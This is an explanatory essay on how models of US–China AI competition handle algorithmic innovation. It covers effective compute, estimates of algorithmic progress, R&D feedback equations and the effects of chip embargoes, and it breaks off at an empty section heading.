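# Algorithmic innovation in models of national AI competition, and its links to chips and electric power

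## What is a feedback term for innovation, and what goes wrong without one?

A model of national AI competition is a set of equations, or sometimes only a diagram, describing how the AI capabilities of two or more countries, usually the United States and China, change over time. Modellers tend to start with things they can count, such as AI chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Algorithmic innovation, the discovery of better methods for building, training or running AI systems, is harder to count, and some models leave it out.

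Algorithmic progress is a large effect to leave out of a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A feedback term for innovation is the part of a model that makes the pace of innovation depend on something else in the model, such as the chips available for experiments, the number of researchers, or how much people have already discovered. Without it, the pace of innovation is either zero or follows a schedule the modeller set in advance.

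### Stocks, flows and loops

The vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a way of modelling that starts from quantities that accumulate. A stock is a quantity at a given moment, such as the number of AI chips in a country's data centres. A flow is the rate at which a stock grows or shrinks, such as the number of chips bought or scrapped per year. Likewise, everything a country's engineers know about training AI systems is a stock, and the discoveries they make each year are a flow into it. Rivals compare stocks, but policies often act on flows. For example, an export ban can stop chip purchases quickly while the chips already in place keep running.

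A feedback loop is a chain of causes by which a quantity affects its own later growth. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, a country with better AI earns more from it, spends the money on chips and trains even better AI. A balancing loop dampens a change, as when new data centres use up spare electricity, power becomes scarce and building slows.

Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier, because researchers build on them, or harder, because the easy ones have already been made. Cunningham and colleagues draw this feedback loop as an arrow from the stock of methods back to the flow of new ones. They also add a longer loop, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which helps with the research.

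### Compute, methods and effective compute

Compute is computation done by AI chips. People count it either as total operations or as operations per second, which causes some confusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, gives orders of magnitude in *GATE* (2025), its model of how automation by AI might change the economy. An Nvidia H100, then the leading chip for training AI, cost about $30,000 and performed around 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 over a year.

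Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If half as much will do, A has doubled. Multiply physical compute by A and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = C × A

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) illustrates effective compute with an example in which each year's innovations let engineers reach the same performance with half the previous year's compute. Effective compute then doubles every year, even if nobody buys a chip. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) had already divided the growth of effective compute among better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

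*GATE* points out that a better method improves the chips a country already owns as well as the ones it buys later. A better chip helps only those who buy it, and this difference matters a good deal for a country under an export ban.

### What a seventh of the chips is worth

Because effective compute is a product, a modeller can convert a shortage of chips into a quantity of innovation. Suppose that a country has a seventh of its rival's chips and that methods improve threefold a year. That rate is close to the finding in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. To match its rival's effective compute, the country needs methods seven times as efficient. The number of years of progress, t, that would supply them follows from

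3^t = 7, so t = ln 7 / ln 3 = 1.95 / 1.10 ≈ 1.8 years.

The numerator, ln 7, is the log gap in chips, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. It is zero at parity. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a country's log gap in effective compute is its log gap in chips plus its log gap in methods. They also compress large ratios, so doubling the shortage from sevenfold to fourteenfold adds only ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.6 years.

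The 1.8 years converts a lead in chips into an equivalent period of progress in methods, and it is easy to misread as a forecast of how far behind the follower will be. Suppose both countries have the same methods and increase their chips 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole world. Because its chips and methods are both improving, the follower reaches the leader's present effective compute in about ten months. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown sevenfold, so the ratio between them is still seven.

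Both inputs are uncertain. A seventh is only an example, and the shortage between the United States and China may be larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that of five American companies at over 70%, a ratio of about fourteen, which is worth 2.4 years. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it probably understates what they can use. Published estimates of the rate run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of training and on which methods count. The sevenfold shortage is worth 4.8 years at the slowest of these rates and ten months at the fastest.

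There may also be no single exchange rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains from better methods depend heavily on how much compute the user has. For small training runs, a decade of innovation may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips. An earlier estimate for language models was 22,000-fold. A country with fewer chips might therefore gain less from the same idea. This correction disadvantages the follower, but it is probably modest between two countries that both train very large models, because a factor of seven is small compared with the range of scales involved.

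### A model that leaves methods out

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a model of strategic competition in which AI methods do not improve. Timothy Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and they study how it contributes to national power.

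They start with the cabinet, which holds 32 accelerators (AI chips) and needs electricity and cooling water. Cabinets fill data centres, and data centres add up to a national total of computing capacity. Electricity, water and accelerators produce compute, while a skilled workforce and datasets go into new frontier models, the most capable of their time.

Around each input Clancy and Naugle place the same arrangement of loops, a standard one in system dynamics called "growth and underinvestment". It works like this:

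1. As a country uses more AI, its demand for an input, say electricity, rises towards the capacity it has.
2. Scarcity opens a gap between the two, and the gap prompts investment.
3. New capacity arrives after a delay. If it arrives in time, growth continues, demand rises again and the cycle repeats.
4. If it does not, the scarcity destroys demand and growth stops.

Steps one to three form a reinforcing loop, and step four forms a balancing one. Because the delays differ between inputs, a country rich in accelerators can grow for a while and then find that it lacks the power or water to run them. Workers are another limit, since training more of them is slow and expensive. Foreign models, infrastructure and staff can lift these limits for a time.

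Each country tries to raise its own limits and may try to lower its rival's through economic pressure, cyberattack or force. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's deliberate targeting of two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026.

They expect all this to produce S-shaped growth. Growth would be fast while resources are plentiful, then slow as the domestic limits take effect, perhaps continue longer with foreign supplies, and finally flatten. This is a hypothesis. They drew the curves from their diagram and past data, and leave a numerical simulation for future work.

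Clancy and Naugle propose four measures of national power. One is total computing capacity, in zettaFLOPS (10^21 operations per second). The other three count the frontier models a country has in the current generation, in the last three generations and in all generations so far. They exclude chip design, data-centre design and "improvements in training and configuration methods for frontier models". They wanted a compact model, which is a fair reason, and they acknowledge at the end that AI may become more efficient. Oddly, though, their supplement scales raw capacity down for idle time, and then down again by a factor of ten because memory cannot keep up with the chips, but never scales it up for better methods. That correction could be just as large within about two years.

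### Which conclusions could change

The ranking of countries could change only if some use better methods than others. If both sides use equally good methods, A multiplies both totals and drops out of the ratio, so counting chips is good enough. If methods differ, even a modest difference can have a large effect. Clancy and Naugle estimate that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei provides 0.67 zettaFLOPS and the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana 1.89. If methods improve threefold a year, Alibaba would close that gap with methods eleven months ahead. Clancy and Naugle's counts of frontier models reflect some of the difference in methods, since a country with poor methods would struggle to field many models. But the counts don't measure how efficiently a country trained its models or how many copies it can run.

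The flat top of the S-curve is more vulnerable. Gains from chips and methods multiply, so if both improve threefold a year, a country's effective compute grows ninefold. If the country then runs out of electricity and can add no more chips, its effective compute still triples every year. Its capability keeps growing, though more slowly, after its chip count has stopped rising.

Algorithmic innovation also changes which uses of AI are out of reach. Clancy and Naugle treat some uses, such as directing a whole national economy, as needing more resources than a nation can obtain. With methods improving threefold a year, a training run that needs nine times a country's capacity today will fit within that capacity in two years, though the leader may be well ahead by then.

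Their list of levers would grow too. Destroying half of a country's data centres would set it back by about seven and a half months of progress in methods, a serious loss though a smaller one than the halved total suggests. Guarding research secrets and hiring away the people who find new methods have little effect in a model of physical inputs, but they would start to matter. The diagram includes skilled workers as people a country needs to build and run its systems, but hiring more of them never increases what a country can do with each chip.

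Other results would still hold. Clancy and Naugle define one of their two measures of sovereignty as the share of a nation's total compute that it controls itself. If its own data centres and the foreign ones it uses run the same methods, A cancels and the share does not change. The warning about mismatched delays would also hold, because no training method speeds up the construction of a power station.

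Researchers test new methods on chips, so innovation may slow if the supply of chips for experiments stops growing. The argument about the S-curve left this out by assuming that methods would keep improving threefold a year in a country that could no longer add chips. If innovation does slow, some of the curve's flat top comes back, and how much depends on how the modeller treats innovation.

### Three ways to treat innovation

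The simplest choice is to leave innovation out, as an early model of an AI race did. "Racing to the precipice" (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gave each team a fixed level of capability and let it decide only how much safety to give up for speed. That was enough to study why racers cut corners. Clancy and Naugle's model covers change over time, so leaving innovation out is a bigger problem there.

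A fixed trend is the next step up. The modeller writes down in advance how AI will improve, and the calendar does the rest. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the economies of China and the United States this way. AI capability in each country follows

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k sets the speed and t₀ is the date of fastest improvement. For China they take k = 0.38 from the spread of the internet there between 2001 and 2011. For the United States they choose 0.30, on the grounds that fewer American organisations use generative AI. Chips and research appear nowhere in the formula. A simulated blockade could remove every chip in either country and s(t) would keep rising on schedule.

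Qian and Liu also run a version in which China's AI efficiency catches up with America's, and Chinese output rises. They fit the closing efficiency gap to the average gap in benchmark scores at the end of 2023 (21.7%) and 2024 (3.4%). Because the simulation assumes that China catches up, it can estimate how this would affect output but not whether it will happen.

The remaining option is to make innovation depend on other variables in the model, which is what a feedback term does. In *GATE*, software efficiency S (the same idea as A) grows at the rate

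Ṡ/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here Ṡ is the flow of improvement, I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall productivity of that research. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as S rises, because researchers have used up the easy ideas; if it is negative, earlier ideas make new ones easier to find. The money for I comes from economic output, which AI raises, so improvements in AI feed back into research spending.

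The choice of variable in the feedback term matters as much as having the term. Because the input in this equation is money, a chip embargo that left research budgets intact would not slow innovation in the model. *GATE* also has a single planner for the whole economy, so anyone modelling a rivalry needs an equation for each side and a link between them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has both, with self-improvement inside each bloc and uneven spillovers of innovation between them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models the technology gap directly and makes it depend on its own size and on how widely each side has deployed AI.

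A small calculation shows how much the choice can change a result. A country with a constant stock of chips suddenly loses half of them, and its effective compute is measured three years later, with the level before the loss set at 1. Methods improve threefold a year unless something slows them. In the last row, the yearly growth of ln A depends on chips with an illustrative elasticity of 0.5, meaning that 1% fewer chips slow it by about 0.5%.

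| Treatment of innovation | Chips intact | Half the chips lost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Fixed trend | 27 | 13.5 | 2-fold |
| Depends on chips | 27 | 5.1 | 5.3-fold |

If the model leaves out innovation, the country ends up weaker than it began. If innovation follows a fixed trend, the country ends up far stronger, and the damage from losing the chips never grows beyond the original factor of two. With the feedback term, the country also ends up stronger, but the damage compounds because having fewer chips slows discovery every year. An elasticity of 0.2 would reduce the shortfall to about threefold, and an elasticity of 1 would raise it to about tenfold.

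## How fast do AI methods improve?

The threefold yearly gain used so far is a round number from a wide spread of estimates. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute a developer needs to reach it. If the compute needed falls by a factor F over t years, A has risen by the same factor, and

yearly multiple m = F^(1/t)

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

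The 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report is a measurement of this kind, with GPT-2's loss as the fixed level. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A 700-fold fall over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 is about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving about every nine months.

| Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
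| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 7.6-fold |
| 2 | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| 4 | 6 months | 1,024-fold |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 7,776-fold |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |

Doubling times make the disagreement between estimates look smaller than it is. The threefold and tenfold annual rates differ by only four months in doubling time, but after five years the tenfold rate produces about 400 times the gain.

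### The historical estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Few of these models performed equally well, so a direct comparison of their compute would have revealed little. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation instead:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

The equation describes how loss falls as N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D, the amount of training text, grow; a, b, α and β are constants. Better methods enter the equation as growth over time in the effective values of N and D, as if a newer model had more parameters and more training text than it really did. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of A.

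"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred version, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold progress a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The paper also estimates that the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that now underlies most language models, was worth about as much as a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

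Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending their trend over nine years, and that their data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also acknowledged that developers adopted better methods and bought more compute at the same time, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. Their equation cannot distinguish better training text from better use of the same text, so both count as algorithmic progress.

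### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies tend to fix a level of capability on benchmarks (standard tests) instead of a level of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single capability scale. At fixed compute, capability rises by about 0.297 units a year. Raising the natural logarithm of compute by one adds 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore adds as much capability as raising the logarithm of compute by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which is about a sixfold increase in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9).

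The estimated rate of improvement depends exponentially on the yearly rise in capability, so modest errors in that rise produce large errors in the estimate. The same study puts the rise between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year. With the divisor unchanged, this gives an improvement in AI methods of 1.8-fold to 20-fold a year.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence again in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for all training is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Epoch AI had published no newer overall figure by late November 2026. Other summaries also give wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of up to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold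 to sixtyfold.

Unlike the historical estimate, Ho's guess covers post-training. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further, for example on problems with checkable answers. They publish very little about the compute they use for this later stage, so nobody has a reliable trend, only estimates for single steps. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, describes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an improvement as big as the Transformer on some benchmarks. This is based on an estimate that they were worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. However, reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training.

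The cost of running a finished model falls at its own rate, which affects how many copies a country can run on its chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on an estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices fell much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, but they also reflect better chips, changes in pricing and the practice of training small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. That practice shifts costs from running a model to training it, while reasoning models shift them the other way. A modeller who multiplies the gains in training by the gains in running may therefore count some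 savings twice.

### Removing innovations one at a time

All these estimates infer progress from models that developers happened to build. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT instead ran experiments. They trained a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method of encoding word order.

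Most of the changes gave less than a twofold improvement, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence) to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes together, the gain was 7.9-fold. They then added published estimates for innovations they had not tested, including better data, which raised the total to about 76-fold and left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

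Their explanation is that some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design. Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the curves imply that the Transformer needs 352 times less compute than the LSTM.

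Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 had favoured bigger models too heavily, which wasted a lot of compute at large budgets. The remaining innovations contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The new design and the new rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

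The total is uncertain because it extrapolates curves from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curve's measured value at the small end fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is only 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Their finding that progress was concentrated in two changes is more robust, since it held in every variation they tried.

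Scale dependence also complicates the idea of a rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model every year, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each word, but uses more compute each time. Although the method never changes, the developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to new ideas may therefore come from bigger training runs that make fuller use of old ones.

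### Why the estimates differ by a factor of ten

Much of the disagreement is about which gains to count. At the slow end, Tadepalli gives a figure of about 9% a year that counts only the pretraining gains a developer gets at any scale. Ho's guess of tenfold a year covers all of training, including any gains that appear only in large runs. The 700-fold fall for GPT-2 covers pretraining at a scale that is now small. A tenfold annual rate would have produced a ten-million-fold fall over the same period.

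*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three similar estimates: the halving time of about eight months for pretraining; a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that implies six months; and a figure of seven and a half months based on the price of running open models. These are estimates of different quantities, so their agreement does little to confirm any of them.

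The data are also thin. One common method is to find models of similar capability and fit a line to their training compute over time, often with only a handful of points. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year. Estimates depend on the statistical method too. According to Epoch AI, the study behind the sixfold estimate gives about twentyfold with a different regression and about tenfold when models are compared directly.

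Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a large jump in A. The saving is real for a developer who can copy a stronger model, but distillation doesn't help the leader build a stronger model than it already has.

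The historical estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for models of national competition, which need to track differences between developers.

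### What scale dependence means for rivals

Suppose the leader has seven times the follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If the gain were the same at every scale, the leader would still have seven times the follower's effective compute, measured as the amount an LSTM would need to perform as well. With the exponents above, effective compute instead rises as physical compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39, so the ratio becomes 7^1.39, or about fifteen. The switch therefore multiplies the follower's effective compute by only about half as much as the leader's.

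The follower's avoidable loss (the part above 1.9) would be 14% higher than the leader's with LSTMs and 20% higher with Transformers. This difference is probably near the upper end for a single innovation, because the Transformer was the most important scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Most of the smaller innovations seem to help equally at every scale, so the follower gets their full benefit.

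Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme case. With T for training compute,

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Once the level of methods (A) exceeds compute (T), capability is capped at T². If both countries have reached that cap and the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, it has a forty-ninth of the leader's capability, and learning more of the leader's methods will not help. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and no data support an effect this strong.

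A single national value of A is therefore misleading. If a modeller gives both countries the same value because they know the same methods, the model overstates what the follower can do. If the modeller infers A from performance, the follower can look like a poor innovator when it just has fewer chips. It is safer to let A vary with the size of the training run and to state which older method it is measured against. In the example, using the Transformer as the reference brings the ratio back from fifteen to seven, though the two countries are unchanged. A single value can also mislead within a country, since a start-up may gain much less from a new method than a leading laboratory does.

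The apparent size of the gap also depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score out of 100, but it may persist or grow on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Two countries' models could therefore both score close to 100% on a test while one remained far more reliable over long tasks.

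A country with fewer chips may also struggle to recognise a good idea, because an innovation that pays off only in large training runs can look unremarkable in a small test. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

This pattern may not be fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A country that expected to stay short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

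## How does innovation depend on chips?

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which change to a model will help, so they train test models to find out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models.

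Experimental compute, written E, is roughly that remainder. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on it as Z.ai, though the periods don't match exactly. A country's chip count is only a rough guide to E, because governments and companies choose how to divide their chips between running experiments and serving customers.

### The Jones law

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces knowledge. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because many earlier models implied that growth would speed up as countries devoted more people to research, and the record of industrial economies showed nothing of the kind. With AI methods as the knowledge and experimental compute as the input, it becomes

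dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the flow of improvement, or how fast algorithmic efficiency A is rising.
- δ is the productivity of research. It absorbs whatever the equation leaves out, such as the skill of the researchers.
- λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the flow. If λ is 0.5, doubling the flow takes four times the compute, perhaps because teams working at the same time duplicate one another's results.
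- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given amount of compute buys the same percentage improvement for ever. If β is 1, it buys half the percentage improvement each time A doubles.

The equation for software in *GATE* has the same form, with money in place of E and φ in place of β.

β varies widely between technologies. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives about 3 for the productivity of the whole American economy and about 0.2 for the density of transistors on a chip, both with λ set to 1. Even at 0.2, chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep density growing at the same rate.

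### Why the gap in methods stops growing

Let g_A be the growth rate of A and g_E the growth rate of E. Dividing the Jones law by A gives

g_A = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time gives

rate of change of ln g_A = λ × g_E − β × g_A

If methods are improving faster than (λ/β) × g_E, the right-hand side is negative and progress slows. If they are improving more slowly than that, progress speeds up. Either way it settles at

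g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and λ/β is 0.5, then methods improve about 1.8-fold a year, which is the square root of 3.3.

Now take two countries with the same δ, λ and β. The follower has a steady seventh of the leader's experimental compute, so E grows equally fast in both, and in the long run A does too. Rearranging the equation for g_A gives the level of methods in each country:

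A = (δ / g_A)^(1/β) × E^(λ/β)

Only E differs between them, so

leader's A / follower's A = 7^(λ/β)

When λ/β is 0.5, the leader's advantage in methods levels off at a factor of about 2.6. If the two countries start with equal methods, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 1.8 after two, 2.1 after three and 2.4 after five.

The gap levels off because the follower is still working on improvements that the leader made earlier, which take less compute than the leader's current ones. Once the gap reaches 2.6, this advantage exactly offsets the follower's smaller supply of chips.

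A country's lag behind the leader, measured in years, is the same for any λ/β. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 1.6 years ago (ln 7 / ln 3.3), so it also has the methods the leader had then. A higher λ/β widens the gap in the quality of their methods, but it speeds up progress in both countries by the same proportion.

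The gap in methods multiplies the gap in chips. If the follower also has a seventh of the leader's chips for training, the leader's effective compute is 7 × 2.6, or about 18, times the follower's. The follower can narrow the gap in methods by putting a larger share of its chips into experiments. If it devotes twice the leader's share, the gap in E falls to 3.5 and the gap in methods to 1.9, but it has fewer chips left for everything else.

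All this assumes that no ideas cross the border and that people do the research without help from AI. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries, since nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the ideas of its own researchers. Ideas from abroad would make the gap smaller than 7^(λ/β). Using AI to do research would probably make it larger, because the leader has better AI and more chips to run it on.

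### When the chips stop coming

The earlier example of a country that loses half its chips assumed that a constant stock of chips has the same percentage effect on innovation every year. This assumption corresponds to β = 0 in the Jones law, and under it the damage from losing chips compounds without limit.

If β is 1 and λ is still 0.5, the country in that example, keeping all its chips but adding none, improves its methods 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. After three years its effective compute is 4.3 times the starting level, compared with 27 times in the earlier calculation. If it loses half its chips, its effective compute reaches 1.7 times the starting level. The gap between the two cases is then 2.6-fold instead of 5.3-fold, and it never exceeds 2.8-fold.

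A country that can add no more chips therefore keeps improving, but more and more slowly, so its progress looks much like the flat top of Clancy and Naugle's S-curve. An embargo does far more damage if it holds a country's chips constant while its rival's keep growing than if it leaves the country a fixed fraction behind.

### How large is the exponent?

Nobody has measured λ/β directly. Researchers infer it from the long-run formula, by dividing the growth of methods by the growth of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for OpenAI from late 2022. They estimated that its compute grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while methods improved threefold. In natural logarithms these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third:

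λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The weights on compute and staff are their shares of research spending. In a competitive market, a company gets the most from its budget by dividing it so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on staff. Compute's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute.

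Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 in a similar way, from methods and research inputs that both triple every year. The agreement is weak evidence for this value, because both calculations use roughly the same estimate of how fast methods improve. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, the first calculation gives 2.0.

These values apply when compute and researchers grow together. If two countries have the same number of researchers and differ only in experimental compute, the exponent is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and a sevenfold shortage of compute makes the follower's methods 3.5 times worse. If the follower also has a seventh of the researchers, the factor is about 6.4. With tenfold progress and equal numbers of researchers, the factor is about 14. The value of 0.5 used above is therefore towards the low end.

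The inputs are hard to count. OpenAI's researchers build on academic work, and Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimate of λ/β. The scale dependence reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests a lower λ/β, because the part of A's growth that comes from bigger training runs raises the estimate even though experiments didn't produce it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that returns to research may be lower than they were in the past if compute is fixed or growing slowly, as it would be under an embargo.

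Some modellers assume a value for how strongly research speed depends on compute, rather than estimating it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an elasticity of one half in its examples, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the Jones law to forecast how AI capability would grow if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

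In their model, time horizon depends on effective training compute, and experimental compute is the only input to better methods. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here s is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective training compute, estimated at about 0.45. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of bigger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments. If g halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

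If a country's compute growth halved, its time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. A rival that kept up the old pace would pull ahead by another factor of two every fourteen months. In the model, a steady shortage of chips does not make the gap keep growing in this way.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

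The slowdown hasn't started yet. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

The link between training compute and time horizon has some experimental support. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the developers kept the methods much the same. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models with the wrong balance of size and training text. The largest models fell slightly below the line. If that flattening is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

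The link between experiments and better methods has no such support. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did staff, budgets and experience, and such smooth trends don't show which factor made the time horizon grow. The forecast scales past horizon growth by the change in compute growth, which doesn't require a value for λ/β. That value will therefore still be unknown even if the forecast turns out to be right.

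Whitfill and colleagues also added researchers to the equation. Halving the growth of compute then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave researchers a weight of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, who had given that weight to compute. Swapping the weights brings the figure slightly closer to 50%. Adding researchers has a small effect here, but that result depends on a particular assumption about how researchers and compute combine, which is the least settled part of the subject.

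### What past innovations cost

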